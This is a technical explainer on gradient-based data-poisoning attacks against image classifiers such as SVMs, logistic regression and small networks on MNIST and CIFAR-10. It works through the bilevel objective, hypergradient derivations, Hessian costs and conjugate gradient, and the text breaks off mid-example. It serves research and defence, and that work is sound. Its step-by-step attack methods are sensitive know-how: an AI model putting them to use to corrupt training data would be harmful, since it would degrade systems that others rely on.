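# Gradient-based data poisoning on high-dimensional images: how the number of features limits the attacker's optimisation

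## What does a gradient-based poisoning attack optimise?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds a few examples to the training set, or alters existing ones, so that the trained model makes more mistakes on untampered data. This can happen wherever a system collects examples from the public. For example, PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, lets users confirm or dispute its verdicts. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that a user who keeps sending wrong feedback could gradually poison the detector.

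In a gradient-based attack, the attacker calculates what values the added examples should contain. Starting from an ordinary example, she works out how a small change in each value would affect the trained model's error, changes the values accordingly, and repeats. In an image, these values are pixel values, so each added image adds hundreds or thousands of unknowns to the calculation.

### Training a classifier

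Supervised learning fits a classifier to labelled examples. Each example consists of *d* numbers, its features, and a correct label such as "spam" or "7". The classifier is a formula with *p* adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as *w*. A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the correct label, and training searches for parameters that make the average loss over the *n* training examples small.

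Most training procedures also use regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values that discourages overfitting to a small sample. Ridge regression, for example, adds half the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, multiplied by a constant λ that sets the strength of the penalty.

A validation set is a batch of labelled examples kept out of training and used to check the model's performance. The attacker needs one too, to measure the damage she does. Because she tunes her poisoning points against that set, the error she measures there is a biased estimate of the error on other data, so researchers report results on a third batch, the test set.

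### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

An availability attack aims to raise the model's overall error until the model is of little use. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) call such attacks indiscriminate in their survey, *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. A targeted attack changes the model's predictions only on chosen test examples and leaves its general performance intact. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) describe an attack on speech recognition that changes how the system classifies one person's utterance of one digit. Attacks of either kind can be "clean-label", which means that the attacker changes the images so slightly that their original labels remain correct and they pass inspection by a human labeller. Most of the early work on handwritten digits concerns availability attacks with visibly altered images and wrong labels.

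Researchers usually start by assuming that the attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, acknowledge that it is generally unrealistic to assume the attacker knows the training data, but do so to analyse the worst case. An attacker who knows less can collect surrogate data from a similar source, or train a surrogate model in place of one she cannot see. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, found that using surrogate data instead of the real training set of 300 files made no substantial difference to their attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files.

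The attacker controls a small fraction of the training set and cannot change the clean examples or the training procedure. She chooses a fixed label for each poisoning point in advance, then optimises only the feature values. In practice, someone else often assigns the labels, so the wrong-label attacks assume a weakness in the labelling process, such as PDFRate's feedback button.

### The bilevel problem

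Write *x*<sub>c</sub> for the features of one poisoning point and *y*<sub>c</sub> for its fixed label. With *m* validation examples and pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{x_c \in [0,1]^d} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\big(y_j, f(x_j; w^\star)\big)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad w^\star \in \arg\min_{w} \; \mathcal{L}\big(D_{\text{tr}} \cup \{(x_c, y_c)\},\, w\big).$$

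Here *f* is the classifier, ℓ the loss on one example, *D*<sub>tr</sub> the set of *n* clean training examples, and 𝓛 the training objective, including regularisation. The second line is ordinary training on the clean data plus the poisoning point. In the first line, the attacker searches the permitted images for the one that leaves the trained model with the highest validation loss. This is called a bilevel problem, because the outer maximisation depends on the solution of an inner minimisation. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) still uses this formulation for poisoning experiments on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

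The poisoning point affects the first line only through *w*★, so the attacker gains from how her image shifts the parameters, not from the model's prediction on that image. Cinà and colleagues observe that the two levels conflict, because training minimises a loss and the attacker maximises one, both on data from the same distribution.

The attacker maximises the loss rather than the error rate because the loss changes gradually, which gives her a gradient to follow. The error rate counts mistakes, so it stays constant under most small changes to a pixel and then jumps. On a small two-dimensional data set, Biggio and colleagues mapped both quantities and found that the loss approximated the error well.

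The limits on the pixels can determine where the poisoning point ends up. Biggio and colleagues note that for a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin, the validation loss grows without bound as the poisoning point moves away from the data. Without a limit, the attacker would keep moving the point outwards. In Biggio and colleagues' two-dimensional example, the point ended up in a corner of the permitted square. Xiao and colleagues had the same problem with PDF files, whose features count keywords, and capped each count at 20.

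### Why the attacker finds only a local optimum

A function is convex when its surface has a single valley, so any route downhill leads to the lowest value. Training is convex for logistic regression, ridge regression and SVMs, but the attacker's problem for these models is not. Convexity guarantees that training finds the best parameters for any given poisoning point, but the validation loss can still have several valleys as the point moves. In an SVM, for instance, the prediction on a validation example includes the weight that training gives the poisoning point multiplied by that point's similarity to the validation example, and both change as the poisoning point moves.

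A case small enough to compute by hand shows the consequence. Fit a line through the origin, *y* = *wx*, by least squares to one clean point at (1, 1) and one poisoning point at (*x*, −1), where the attacker may choose any *x* between −1 and 3. Training is convex and has the single solution

$$w^\star = \frac{1 - x}{1 + x^2}.$$

Suppose the validation loss is (*w*★ − 1)², the squared distance from the true slope. Over the permitted range this loss has two peaks, one of about 0.04 at *x* ≈ −0.41 and one of about 1.46 at *x* ≈ 2.41. An attacker who starts between −1 and 0 and always moves uphill stops at the lower peak, although a point at the higher one would do about 34 times as much damage.

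With one or two features, the attacker could avoid getting stuck at a local optimum by retraining the model at every point of a grid, which is how Biggio and colleagues drew the whole error surface for their two-dimensional data. With 784 features, a grid with only two values per pixel has about 10<sup>236</sup> points. Exact methods exist, but they are still limited to modest problems. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) reports exact guarantees for small, linear models, but its method needs much more computation than incomplete methods.

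So the attacker settles for gradient ascent, which follows the steepest uphill direction from its starting point. Restarting from new points helps, and in the digit experiments of *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), the researchers ran the attack from five starting points and kept the best result. Biggio and colleagues judged that their ascent reliably found good local maxima, but could check this against the full surface only in two dimensions.

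### Images as feature spaces

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, so *d* = 784. The raw pixel values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 to scale them to between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of objects and animals in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so *d* = 3,072, almost four times as many as in MNIST.

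Much of the early poisoning research used data with far fewer features than images have. Spambase, for example, is a collection of 4,601 emails. The version that Muñoz-González and colleagues used has 54 features per email, each recording whether a given word is present, while an MNIST image has more than fourteen times as many features.

An attacker who injects *q* points chooses *q* times *d* values. The table gives this count for the largest attack in several published set-ups. The two-feature example comes from SecML's *Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning models*, a tutorial for a Python library of attacks.

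| Data | Features per point (*d*) | Poisoning points (*q*) | Values to choose (*q* × *d*) | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Artificial clusters | 2 | 20 | 40 | SecML |
| Spambase | 54 | 20 | 1,080 | Muñoz-González and colleagues |
| Ransomware | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | Muñoz-González and colleagues |
| PDF malware | 114 | 75 | 8,550 | Xiao and colleagues |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 784 | 60 | 47,040 | Muñoz-González and colleagues |

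Sixty CIFAR-10 images would bring the count to 184,320. These products measure the size of the space the attacker searches. The running time also depends on other quantities, including the number of parameters and the number of times she has to retrain.

A pixel with 256 levels is close enough to continuous for small steps along the gradient to make sense. In this respect pixels suit a gradient method better than shorter descriptions, such as which words appear in an email. A word is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot change it by a small amount. Xiao and colleagues suggest using the gradient in such cases only as a hint about which features to change, one at a time.

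### The attack loop

For a single poisoning point, the basic procedure runs as follows:

1. Copy a real image and give it a wrong label.
2. Train the model on the clean data plus this point.
3. Compute the hypergradient, which is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the point's *d* feature values, including their effect through training.
4. Move the feature values a small distance in that direction.
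5. Project the result back into the permitted range, which for pixels means setting any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the validation loss no longer rises appreciably.

Biggio and colleagues warn that the ascent can halt if the starting image is too close to the boundary of the class whose label it carries, because the image may then drift to where it has no influence on the SVM. The step size is a compromise between the number of iterations and the computation each one takes. Biggio and colleagues used a small fixed step because testing larger ones would have required computationally intensive updates to the trained model. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, instead tried up to 20 step sizes per iteration to reduce the number of iterations, and still typically needed about a hundred to converge.

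Biggio and colleagues applied the procedure to pairs of MNIST digits, with 100 training images and 500 validation images. A 7 labelled as a 1 gradually lost the bend in its lower stroke and came to look like a 1, and a 9 labelled as an 8 grew rounder at the bottom. In the runs they showed, a single poisoning image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. These runs overstate the attack's typical effect. When the 2014 study repeated the digit experiment over many random samples, the attacker needed at least 4–6% of the training data to reach the same error.

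The 2–5% error in these runs was measured with the mislabelled image in the training set, before any change to its pixels. It therefore represents the usual baseline, the label flip, in which the attacker injects unmodified examples with wrong labels. A label flip takes little computation, since it requires neither a gradient nor a training run, and the gap between it and the full attack shows how much optimising the pixels adds. The baseline is weak, however, because experimenters generally flip labels at random. Cinà and colleagues report that random flips can be far from the most harmful choice, while finding the best set of flips is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no efficient exact method is known. An attack that does more damage than random flips may therefore still do less than well-chosen ones.

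Attackers who place several points usually optimise them one at a time. In the algorithm of Xiao and colleagues, the attacker puts all *q* starting points into the training set, adjusts each in turn while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until the objective settles. This is more flexible than adding points one by one and leaving them fixed, because the attacker can revise early points after later ones have moved. It is also slow, because every adjustment requires a model trained on the current versions of all the other points. The regression attack in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) instead moves a whole batch of points together to reduce computation.

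## Why do hundreds of pixels make the attack expensive?

In each round of the attack loop, nearly all the computation goes into training the model and computing the hypergradient. Updating an MNIST image and projecting it back into the permitted range takes only a few operations for each of its 784 pixels. The attacker's method for obtaining the hypergradient and the model under attack determine how strongly the number of features *d* affects the training and hypergradient steps.

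### Changing one pixel at a time

The most direct way to estimate a gradient is the finite-difference method, which changes one input slightly, recomputes the output, and divides the change in the output by the change in the input. In the earlier example, a line is fitted to a clean point at (1, 1) and a poisoning point at (*x*, −1). At *x* = 1, training gives a slope of 0 and a validation loss of 1. At *x* = 1.01, retraining gives a loss of about 1.0099. The loss rises by 0.0099 when *x* changes by 0.01, so the estimated gradient is 0.99, compared with a true value of 1.

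That estimate took two training runs for one feature. With *d* features, the attacker needs *d* + 1 runs to estimate the gradient for a single step, which is 785 runs for an MNIST image and 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 image. A hundred steps on one MNIST image would take 78,500 runs. The runs must also be very precise, because a small change to one pixel of one image among a thousand barely changes the trained model. If training stops slightly early, the leftover error can be larger than the difference she wants to measure.

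Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, used a cheaper version of this idea, which they call the direct gradient method. They do not retrain the network for every change. They start from a trained network and let each poisoned image alter it by a single training update, as might happen in a system that keeps learning from new data. The method runs as follows:

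1. Take a normal image with a wrong label, such as a 5 labelled as a 6, and update the trained network once on it.
2. Measure the updated network's loss on a group of normal images, typically 100.
3. Add a small amount to one pixel, inject the changed image and measure the loss again. Divide the difference in loss by the amount added, and do the same for every other pixel.
4. Move each pixel by a fixed amount, such as 0.1, up or down according to the sign of its estimated gradient.
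5. Return to step 1, and stop when the loss on the normal images settles.

Step 3 takes most of the computation. With a group of 100 normal images, it needs 78,400 predictions per round on MNIST and 307,200 on CIFAR-10. A group of 1,000 makes the attack more stable but multiplies both figures by ten. The method uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, but it still has to test every pixel to find that sign.

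Yang and colleagues state that the computation is proportional to the dimension of the input and to the complexity of the target model. On raw pixels these two factors can grow together. Their MNIST network has 64 hidden units, each connected to all 784 pixels, so 50,176 of its 50,890 parameters are weights on pixels. The same design on CIFAR-10 would have 197,322 parameters. There would be 3.9 times as many pixels to test and a network 3.9 times as large to run for each test, so a round would take about fifteen times as much computation. (For CIFAR-10 they in fact used LeNet, a small convolutional network, whose filters are shared across the image.)

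They chose this method because the exact gradient contains a second derivative, which describes how a change in a pixel alters the training update to each weight. They judged this derivative difficult to compute by a formula or by anything like backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradients. In the same year, however, Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided computing the whole table of second derivatives, because the attacker needs only its product with one vector. She can approximate that product by the difference between two ordinary gradients with respect to the image, and backpropagation returns all 784 or 3,072 values of such a gradient at once. The factor of *d* in the direct gradient method therefore comes from testing pixels separately, not from the bilevel problem itself.

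### Differentiating the training condition

The exact alternative is implicit differentiation, which obtains the hypergradient from the fact that training has finished. Write *V* for the validation loss. It depends on the poisoning point *x*<sub>c</sub> only through the trained parameters *w*★, so by the chain rule

$$\nabla_{x_c} V = \left(\frac{\partial w^\star}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_w V.$$

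The last factor is easy to compute. It is an ordinary gradient with *p* entries, which give the change in validation loss for a small change in each parameter. The derivative of *w*★ is harder. It is a table with *p* rows and *d* columns that shows how each trained parameter would respond to each pixel, and the attacker usually has no formula for *w*★ to differentiate.

She does know one thing about *w*★. At the end of training, the gradient of the training objective is zero, and this holds wherever she puts the poisoning point:

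$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L}\big(x_c, w^\star(x_c)\big) = 0.$$

If she moves *x*<sub>c</sub> slightly, the left-hand side changes in two ways: directly, because the poisoning point has moved, and indirectly, because the parameters have moved in response. The two changes must cancel, since the sum has to stay at zero. Let *G* be the derivative of the training gradient with respect to *x*<sub>c</sub>, with the parameters held fixed, and let *H* be the Hessian, the *p*-by-*p* matrix of second derivatives of the training objective with respect to the parameters. Then

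$$G + H\,\frac{\partial w^\star}{\partial x_c} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial w^\star}{\partial x_c} = -H^{-1}G,$$

and substituting this into the chain rule gives the hypergradient:

$$\nabla_{x_c} V = -\,G^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_w V.$$

In the line-fitting example, all three factors are single numbers. If the training objective is half the sum of the squared errors, then *H* = 1 + *x*² and *G* = 2*w*★*x* + 1. At *x* = 1 these equal 2 and 1, and the gradient of the validation loss (*w* − 1)² is −2. The hypergradient is −1 × ½ × (−2) = 1, which finite differences approximated as 0.99. Computing it this way takes one training run instead of two. *G* is zero at both peaks of the validation loss, so an attacker who follows the gradient stops there.

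For an image, the formula returns all *d* values together, again after a single training run, but it uses the inverse of *H*. Muñoz-González and colleagues report that computing and inverting *H* takes O(*p*³) time and O(*p*²) memory, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the time by eight and the memory by four. Inverting the matrix means solving *p* linear systems, one for each column. An attacker can avoid this with conjugate gradient, an iterative method that solves a linear system using only matrix-vector products, but the early attacks on convex models worked with the matrix itself.

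The number of features does not appear in O(*p*³). It appears openly only in *G*, which has *p* rows and *d* columns, and even this table can be cheap to use. For logistic regression with two classes, let *s* be the probability that the model gives to class 1 for the poisoning image, *y*<sub>c</sub> its label (0 or 1), and *w* and *b* the pixel weights and the constant term. Solving *Hv* = ∇<sub>w</sub>*V* gives a vector *v* with one part *v*<sub>w</sub> for the pixel weights and one number *v*<sub>b</sub> for the constant. Up to the scaling of the training loss, the hypergradient is then

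$$-\Big[(s - y_c)\,v_w + s(1-s)\,(x_c^\top v_w + v_b)\,w\Big].$$

Both *v*<sub>w</sub> and *w* have one entry per pixel, so each step moves the image along a mixture of two image-sized patterns. Computing the mixture takes a few multiplications per pixel.

### How large the Hessian becomes

When a model takes raw pixels as input, the number of pixels *d* affects the size of the Hessian through the number of parameters *p*. A linear classifier for two classes has one weight per pixel and a constant, so *p* = *d* + 1. For ten classes it has ten sets of these, so *p* = 10(*d* + 1). The table gives the size of the Hessian for several models, at 8 bytes per entry, and the computation needed to invert it, which grows as *p*³, relative to the model for two MNIST digits.

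| Model and data | *d* | *p* | Entries in the Hessian | Memory | Inversion, relative to two MNIST digits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear, Spambase | 54 | 55 | 3,025 | 24 kB | 0.0003 |
| Linear, two MNIST digits | 784 | 785 | 616,225 | 5 MB | 1 |
| Linear, two CIFAR-10 classes | 3,072 | 3,073 | 9.4 million | 76 MB | 60 |
| Linear, ten MNIST digits | 784 | 7,850 | 61.6 million | 493 MB | 1,000 |
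| Linear, ten CIFAR-10 classes | 3,072 | 30,730 | 944 million | 7.6 GB | 60,000 |
| Yang and colleagues' MNIST network | 784 | 50,890 | 2.6 billion | 21 GB | 270,000 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 784 | 450,000 | 203 billion | 1.6 TB | 190 million |

The last row uses the approximate size of the convolutional network that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked by other means. For a two-class linear model, going from the 54 word features of Spambase to 784 pixels multiplies the computation needed for the inversion by about 2,900, and going on to CIFAR-10 multiplies it by another 60. But four of the seven rows have the same number of pixels, and their memory requirements range from 5 megabytes to 1.6 terabytes because the number of classes and the model design differ.

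The inversion is not a serious obstacle for two MNIST digits. It takes on the order of 785³, or about 484 million, multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second. Filling in the matrix takes a similar number, about 616 million for 1,000 training images, because each image contributes to every entry. An attacker of a two-class linear model can repeat these steps many times, though not without limit. For the convolutional network, the matrix would not even fit in an ordinary computer's memory.

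Having many pixels and few training images causes a separate problem, because the formula requires an invertible Hessian. In logistic regression, each training example adds curvature to the loss in only one direction, so 100 clean images and one poisoning image cover at most 101 independent directions in the 785-dimensional parameter space. Without regularisation, the loss is flat in the remaining directions and the Hessian has no inverse. A ridge penalty on every parameter fixes this by adding λ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian.

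Neural networks are harder still because their training is not convex, so a zero gradient does not guarantee a minimum, and training usually stops well before the gradient reaches zero. Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that the computed hypergradient may then be too imprecise to use. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues still gave the computational demands of exact hypergradients, especially for neural networks, as their reason for using approximations.

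### Support vector machines

The attack of Biggio and colleagues also differentiates the conditions that hold at the end of training, but for an SVM these lead to a much smaller matrix. An SVM can express its prediction through the training examples instead of through one weight per pixel:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j} \alpha_j\, y_j\, K(x_j, x) + b.$$

Each label *y*<sub>j</sub> is +1 or −1, and the kernel function *K* measures how similar two images are. For a linear SVM, *K* is their dot product. Training sets the constant *b* and, for each example, a weight α<sub>j</sub> between 0 and a fixed limit *C*.

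Write *g*<sub>i</sub> = *y*<sub>i</sub>*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) − 1 for the distance by which an example clears the margin, measured in units of the SVM's output. Training sorts the examples into three groups:

- Reserve points lie safely beyond the margin, with *g*<sub>i</sub> > 0. Their weight is 0 and they have no influence on the model.
- Margin support vectors lie exactly on the margin, with *g*<sub>i</sub> = 0. Their weights are between 0 and *C*.
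- Error support vectors lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, with *g*<sub>i</sub> < 0. Their weight is *C*.

Suppose the poisoning image lies on the wrong side for its label, so its weight α<sub>c</sub> equals *C*, and the attacker changes one of its pixels very slightly. If no example changes group, the reserve points keep the weight 0 and the error support vectors keep the weight *C*. Only the margin support vectors' weights and the constant *b* can change. They must change so that each margin support vector stays on the margin and the weighted labels still sum to zero, as SVM training also requires.

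Let *S* be the set of margin support vectors, and let *Q*<sub>ij</sub> = *y*<sub>i</sub>*y*<sub>j</sub>*K*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>j</sub>). Differentiating both conditions with respect to pixel *l* of the poisoning image gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & y_S^{\top} \\ y_S & Q_{SS} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \partial b / \partial x_{c,l} \\ \partial \alpha_S / \partial x_{c,l} \end{bmatrix} = -\,\alpha_c \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ \partial Q_{Sc} / \partial x_{c,l} \end{bmatrix}.$$

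There is one equation for each margin support vector and one for the sum of the labels. The matrix on the left does not depend on *l*, so the attacker inverts it once per step and uses the inverse for all *d* pixels. With 100 clean training images, the matrix has at most 101 rows and columns, or 10,201 entries. The Hessian of a logistic regression on the same images has about sixty times as many.

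The rest of the derivation carries this response over to the validation loss. Biggio and colleagues used the hinge loss, which is zero for a validation image that clears the margin and −*g*<sub>k</sub> for one that does not. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_{x_c} V = -\,\alpha_c \sum_{k:\, g_k < 0} \left( \frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial x_c} + M_k\, \frac{\partial Q_{Sc}}{\partial x_c} \right).$$

The first term in the brackets is the poisoning image's direct effect on the prediction for validation image *k*. The second is its indirect effect, through the margin support vectors and the constant. *M*<sub>k</sub> is a row of numbers, one per margin support vector, which the attacker computes from the inverted matrix and the similarities between image *k* and the support vectors. The formula printed in the 2012 paper omits the leading minus sign that the paper's own definition of the loss requires,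 so implementing it as printed would move the image in the direction that lowers the loss.

For a linear kernel, the derivative of *K*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>c</sub>) with respect to the poisoning image is the image *x*<sub>i</sub>. Each pixel of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the same pixel in the margin support vectors and in the validation images that fail to clear the margin, with the same weights for every pixel. Quadrupling the number of pixels *d* quadruples the number of sums and the length of the dot products, but the number of training examples still limits the size of the matrix, so the cost is linear in *d*.

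The same holds for the two non-linear kernels in the paper. With the radial basis function kernel, which measures similarity by distance, the derivative is a multiple of the difference *x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*<sub>c</sub>, so it again has one number per pixel. This kernel corresponds to a linear model with infinitely many features, so an attacker could not write down its Hessian weight by weight.

The saving depends on a small training set. If a large one produced 5,000 margin support vectors, the matrix would have 25 million entries, about forty times as many as the Hessian for two MNIST digits. For linear models, the attacker can often choose whichever formulation needs less computation. The Hessian of the ridge-penalised logistic regression above is the sum of λ on the diagonal and 101 simple terms, one per example. The Sherman–Morrison–Woodbury formula, which Biggio and colleagues also used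 for their matrix, therefore reduces the problem to inverting a 101-by-101 matrix. A two-class linear model requires computation that grows with the cube of the number of pixels only when the training examples outnumber the pixels and the attacker insists on an exact inverse.

### What the small matrix made possible

The digit experiments fit this description closely, with only 100 training images for 784 pixels. Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs with *C* fixed at 1 and measured the damage on MNIST's test images, about 2,000 per digit. They tested 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. In the last pair, the attack surrounded a 4 with a rounded halo of noise that made it look more like a 0.

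A single image was enough in the showcase runs because they used restarts, while the average run needed at least 4–6% of the training data. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* reports that the averaged runs used no restarts. With 100 clean images, 4–6% means roughly four to six poisoning images, so the attacker optimises about five images with or without restarts to reach an error of 15–20%. Results also varied widely between runs, which the researchers attributed to the small training and validation sets.

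The fixed value of *C* probably also makes the attack look more damaging than it would otherwise. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found this effect in logistic regression and neural networks when the experimenter held the strength of regularisation constant. If a defender instead sets it using a small trusted data set, regularisation becomes stronger as the number of poisoning points grows, which reduces their effect. They did not test SVMs, but *C* plays the same role there by limiting the weight of any one example.

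The attack needs so many steps because the matrix describes the SVM's response only while every example stays in its group. Once the poisoning image moves far enough to push a reserve point onto the margin, or a margin support vector off it, the set *S* changes and the old gradient no longer applies. It is hard to calculate in advance how far the image can move before this happens, so Biggio and colleagues took "many tiny gradient steps" and suggested that later work look for the largest step that leaves the groups intact.

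### Retraining at every step

Every step changes the training set, so every step needs a newly trained model. SVMs again need less computation, because an incremental algorithm can adjust the old solution after a small change to one image. Biggio and colleagues relied on this. With other models, the attacker generally has to retrain at each step, and if she uses implicit differentiation, she has to continue until the training gradient is very close to zero. Muñoz-González and colleagues say the older attacks were too demanding for many practical settings because of this full retraining and the computation needed for the gradient itself.

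The amount of computation in a training run depends only moderately on the number of pixels. One pass of gradient descent over *n* images with a two-class linear model takes about 2*n*(*d* + 1) multiplications, half for the predictions and half for the gradient. For 1,000 MNIST images that is about 1.6 million, so one inversion of the Hessian takes as much computation as roughly 300 passes. With ten digits instead of two, training takes ten times as much computation and the inversion a thousand times as much, so one inversion is equivalent to about 30,000 passes. In a convolutional network, the number of filter weights does not depend on the size of the image, but the network applies each filter at every position, so the time per image still grows with the number of pixels.

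Retraining takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to do it so many times. If she optimises her points one at a time, she trains the model once per step, for every point, on every pass over the set. Suppose she places 60 points, takes 100 steps on each and goes over the whole set twice. She then trains the model 12,000 times. Five restarts would bring the total to 60,000, and if she tries several step sizes at each step, every trial adds another training run. The number of features, *d*, does not enter into any of these counts.

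The attacker could reduce the number of training runs by moving all the poisoning points at once, because one trained model is enough to compute the gradient for every point. If the model has an explicit Hessian, one inversion is also enough for all the points. The total would fall from 12,000 training runs to 100 if the joint ascent also converged in 100 steps. Biggio and colleagues optimised one point at a time and left simultaneous steps to future work.

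### Cost per gradient and number of gradients

The attack's total computation is roughly the number of gradients multiplied by the computation needed for each one, including the training run before it. The number of features affects these two quantities differently, and a method that lowers one may not change the other.

How *d*, the number of features, affects the work of computing a single gradient depends on the attacker's method. Finite differences multiply the number of evaluations by *d*. Inverting the Hessian of a linear model on raw pixels takes about *d*³ operations. The SVM derivation takes a number of operations linear in *d*, plus those needed to invert a matrix whose size depends on the training set.

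The number of gradients the attack needs is harder to predict. For a smooth objective, the standard bound on the number of gradient ascent steps depends on how much higher the objective can rise and how quickly its gradient changes. The number of variables does not appear in the bound, so an attack on 3,072 pixels could converge in the same number of steps as one on 784, provided the larger problem is equally smooth.

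In the SVM attack, Biggio and colleagues scaled each gradient to length 1 before multiplying it by the step size, so every step covers the same distance however many pixels the image has. But the greatest possible distance between two images grows with the number of pixels. For images with *d* values between 0 and 1, it is √*d*, which is 28 for MNIST and about 55 for CIFAR-10. If the poisoning image has to move a similar fraction of that distance, it needs about twice as many steps of the same length on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST. The attacker can lengthen the steps to compensate, but the groups of support vectors limit how long they can be.

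## Can the gradient be computed without inverting the Hessian?

The hypergradient, −*G*<sup>⊤</sup>*H*<sup>−1</sup>∇<sub>w</sub>*V*, contains the inverse of the Hessian, but the attacker needs only the product of that inverse with one vector, the gradient of the validation loss. She can compute this product by solving a single system of linear equations.

### One linear system for all the pixels

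The order in which the attacker multiplies the three factors does not change the answer, but it changes the amount of work. Suppose she starts with *H*<sup>−1</sup>*G*. Every column of *G* belongs to one pixel and gives its own linear system, so she solves *d* systems. Inverting *H* instead, as in the older attacks that Muñoz-González and colleagues describe, takes *p* systems. Starting from the other end, she solves

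$$H v = \nabla_w V \qquad\text{and then computes}\qquad \nabla_{x_c} V = -\,G^{\top} v.$$

The vector *v* has *p* entries, one per parameter, and finding it takes one solve regardless of the number of pixels. Each entry measures how much the validation loss would change if the training gradient for that parameter were slightly disturbed. Multiplying by *G*<sup>⊤</sup> then adds up the disturbances that each pixel causes.

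The attacker can also use the same *v* for every poisoning point, because *v* depends on the trained model and the validation data but not on the point being moved. The table gives the number of linear systems to solve for a linear classifier with ten classes.

| Data and poisoning points | One system per feature | One system per parameter | Reordered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, 1 point | 784 | 7,850 | 1 |
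| MNIST, 60 points | 47,040 | 7,850 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 point | 3,072 | 30,730 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 60 points | 184,320 | 30,730 | 1 |

Reordering matters most with an iterative solver, which has to start again for each right-hand side. An attacker with the full Hessian in memory benefits less, because she can factorise it once and reuse the factors for all of them.

### Multiplying by a matrix without writing it down

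An iterative solver needs only products of *H* with vectors, and the attacker can approximate each product *Hz* from two training gradients:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w + hz) - \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w)}{h}.$$

The attacker moves the parameters a short distance *h* along *z* and measures how much the gradient changes. If *h* is too large, the curvature changes along the way, and if it is too small, rounding errors dominate the difference. The gradient at the original parameters stays the same throughout the solve, so each further Hessian-vector product takes only one new gradient.

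Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, removed the need to choose *h*. His method takes the derivative of ∇<sub>w</sub>𝓛(*w* + *rz*) with respect to the number *r* at *r* = 0, and applies this rule to every line of the program that computes the gradient. A line that multiplies two numbers, *a* and *b*, gains a companion line that computes *a*′*b* + *ab*′. Each operation therefore brings a small, fixed amount of extra work, and the whole product takes about as much computation as a gradient. Modern software for automatic differentiation reaches the same result by another route, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use for poisoning:

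$$Hz = \nabla_w\big(z^{\top}\nabla_w \mathcal{L}\big), \qquad G^{\top}v = \nabla_{x_c}\big(v^{\top}\nabla_w \mathcal{L}\big).$$

In both formulas, the expression in brackets is a single number, so one backward pass gives all its derivatives. In the second formula, only the poisoning point's loss depends on *x*<sub>c</sub>, so the calculation involves only that image.

For the convolutional network, the Hessian would fill 1.6 terabytes, while *v* takes up 3.6 megabytes. Whether the iterative method is also faster depends on how many products the solver needs. For a linear model of two MNIST digits with 1,000 training images, it is faster than filling in and inverting the Hessian if it stops within about 700 products. For ten digits, the limit is above 30,000.

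### Conjugate gradient

Conjugate gradient treats the linear system as a minimisation problem. If every eigenvalue of *H* is positive, the function ½*v*<sup>⊤</sup>*Hv* − *v*<sup>⊤</sup>∇<sub>w</sub>*V* has a single minimum, at the solution of *Hv* = ∇<sub>w</sub>*V*. The method minimises this function along one direction at a time, choosing each direction so that progress along it does not undo the progress made along earlier ones.

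Take the system

$$\begin{bmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{bmatrix} v = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

and start from *v* = (0, 0). The residual, which is the right-hand side minus *Hv*, is (1, 2), and the first direction is the same vector. Its product with the matrix is (6, 7). The best step length is the squared length of the residual, 5, divided by the direction's dot product with (6, 7), which is 20. So the step length is ¼, the new estimate is (¼, ½), and the new residual is (1, 2) − ¼(6, 7) = (−½, ¼).

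Plain steepest descent would now follow this residual and arrive at (1/12, 7/12), which is close but wrong. Conjugate gradient first adds a fraction of the old direction. The fraction is the ratio of the squared lengths of the new and old residuals, (5/16)/5 = 1/16, which gives the direction (−7/16, 6/16). The matrix turns this into (−22/16, 11/16), whose dot product with the first direction is zero, so the second step leaves the first one's work intact. The step length is 4/11, and the estimate becomes

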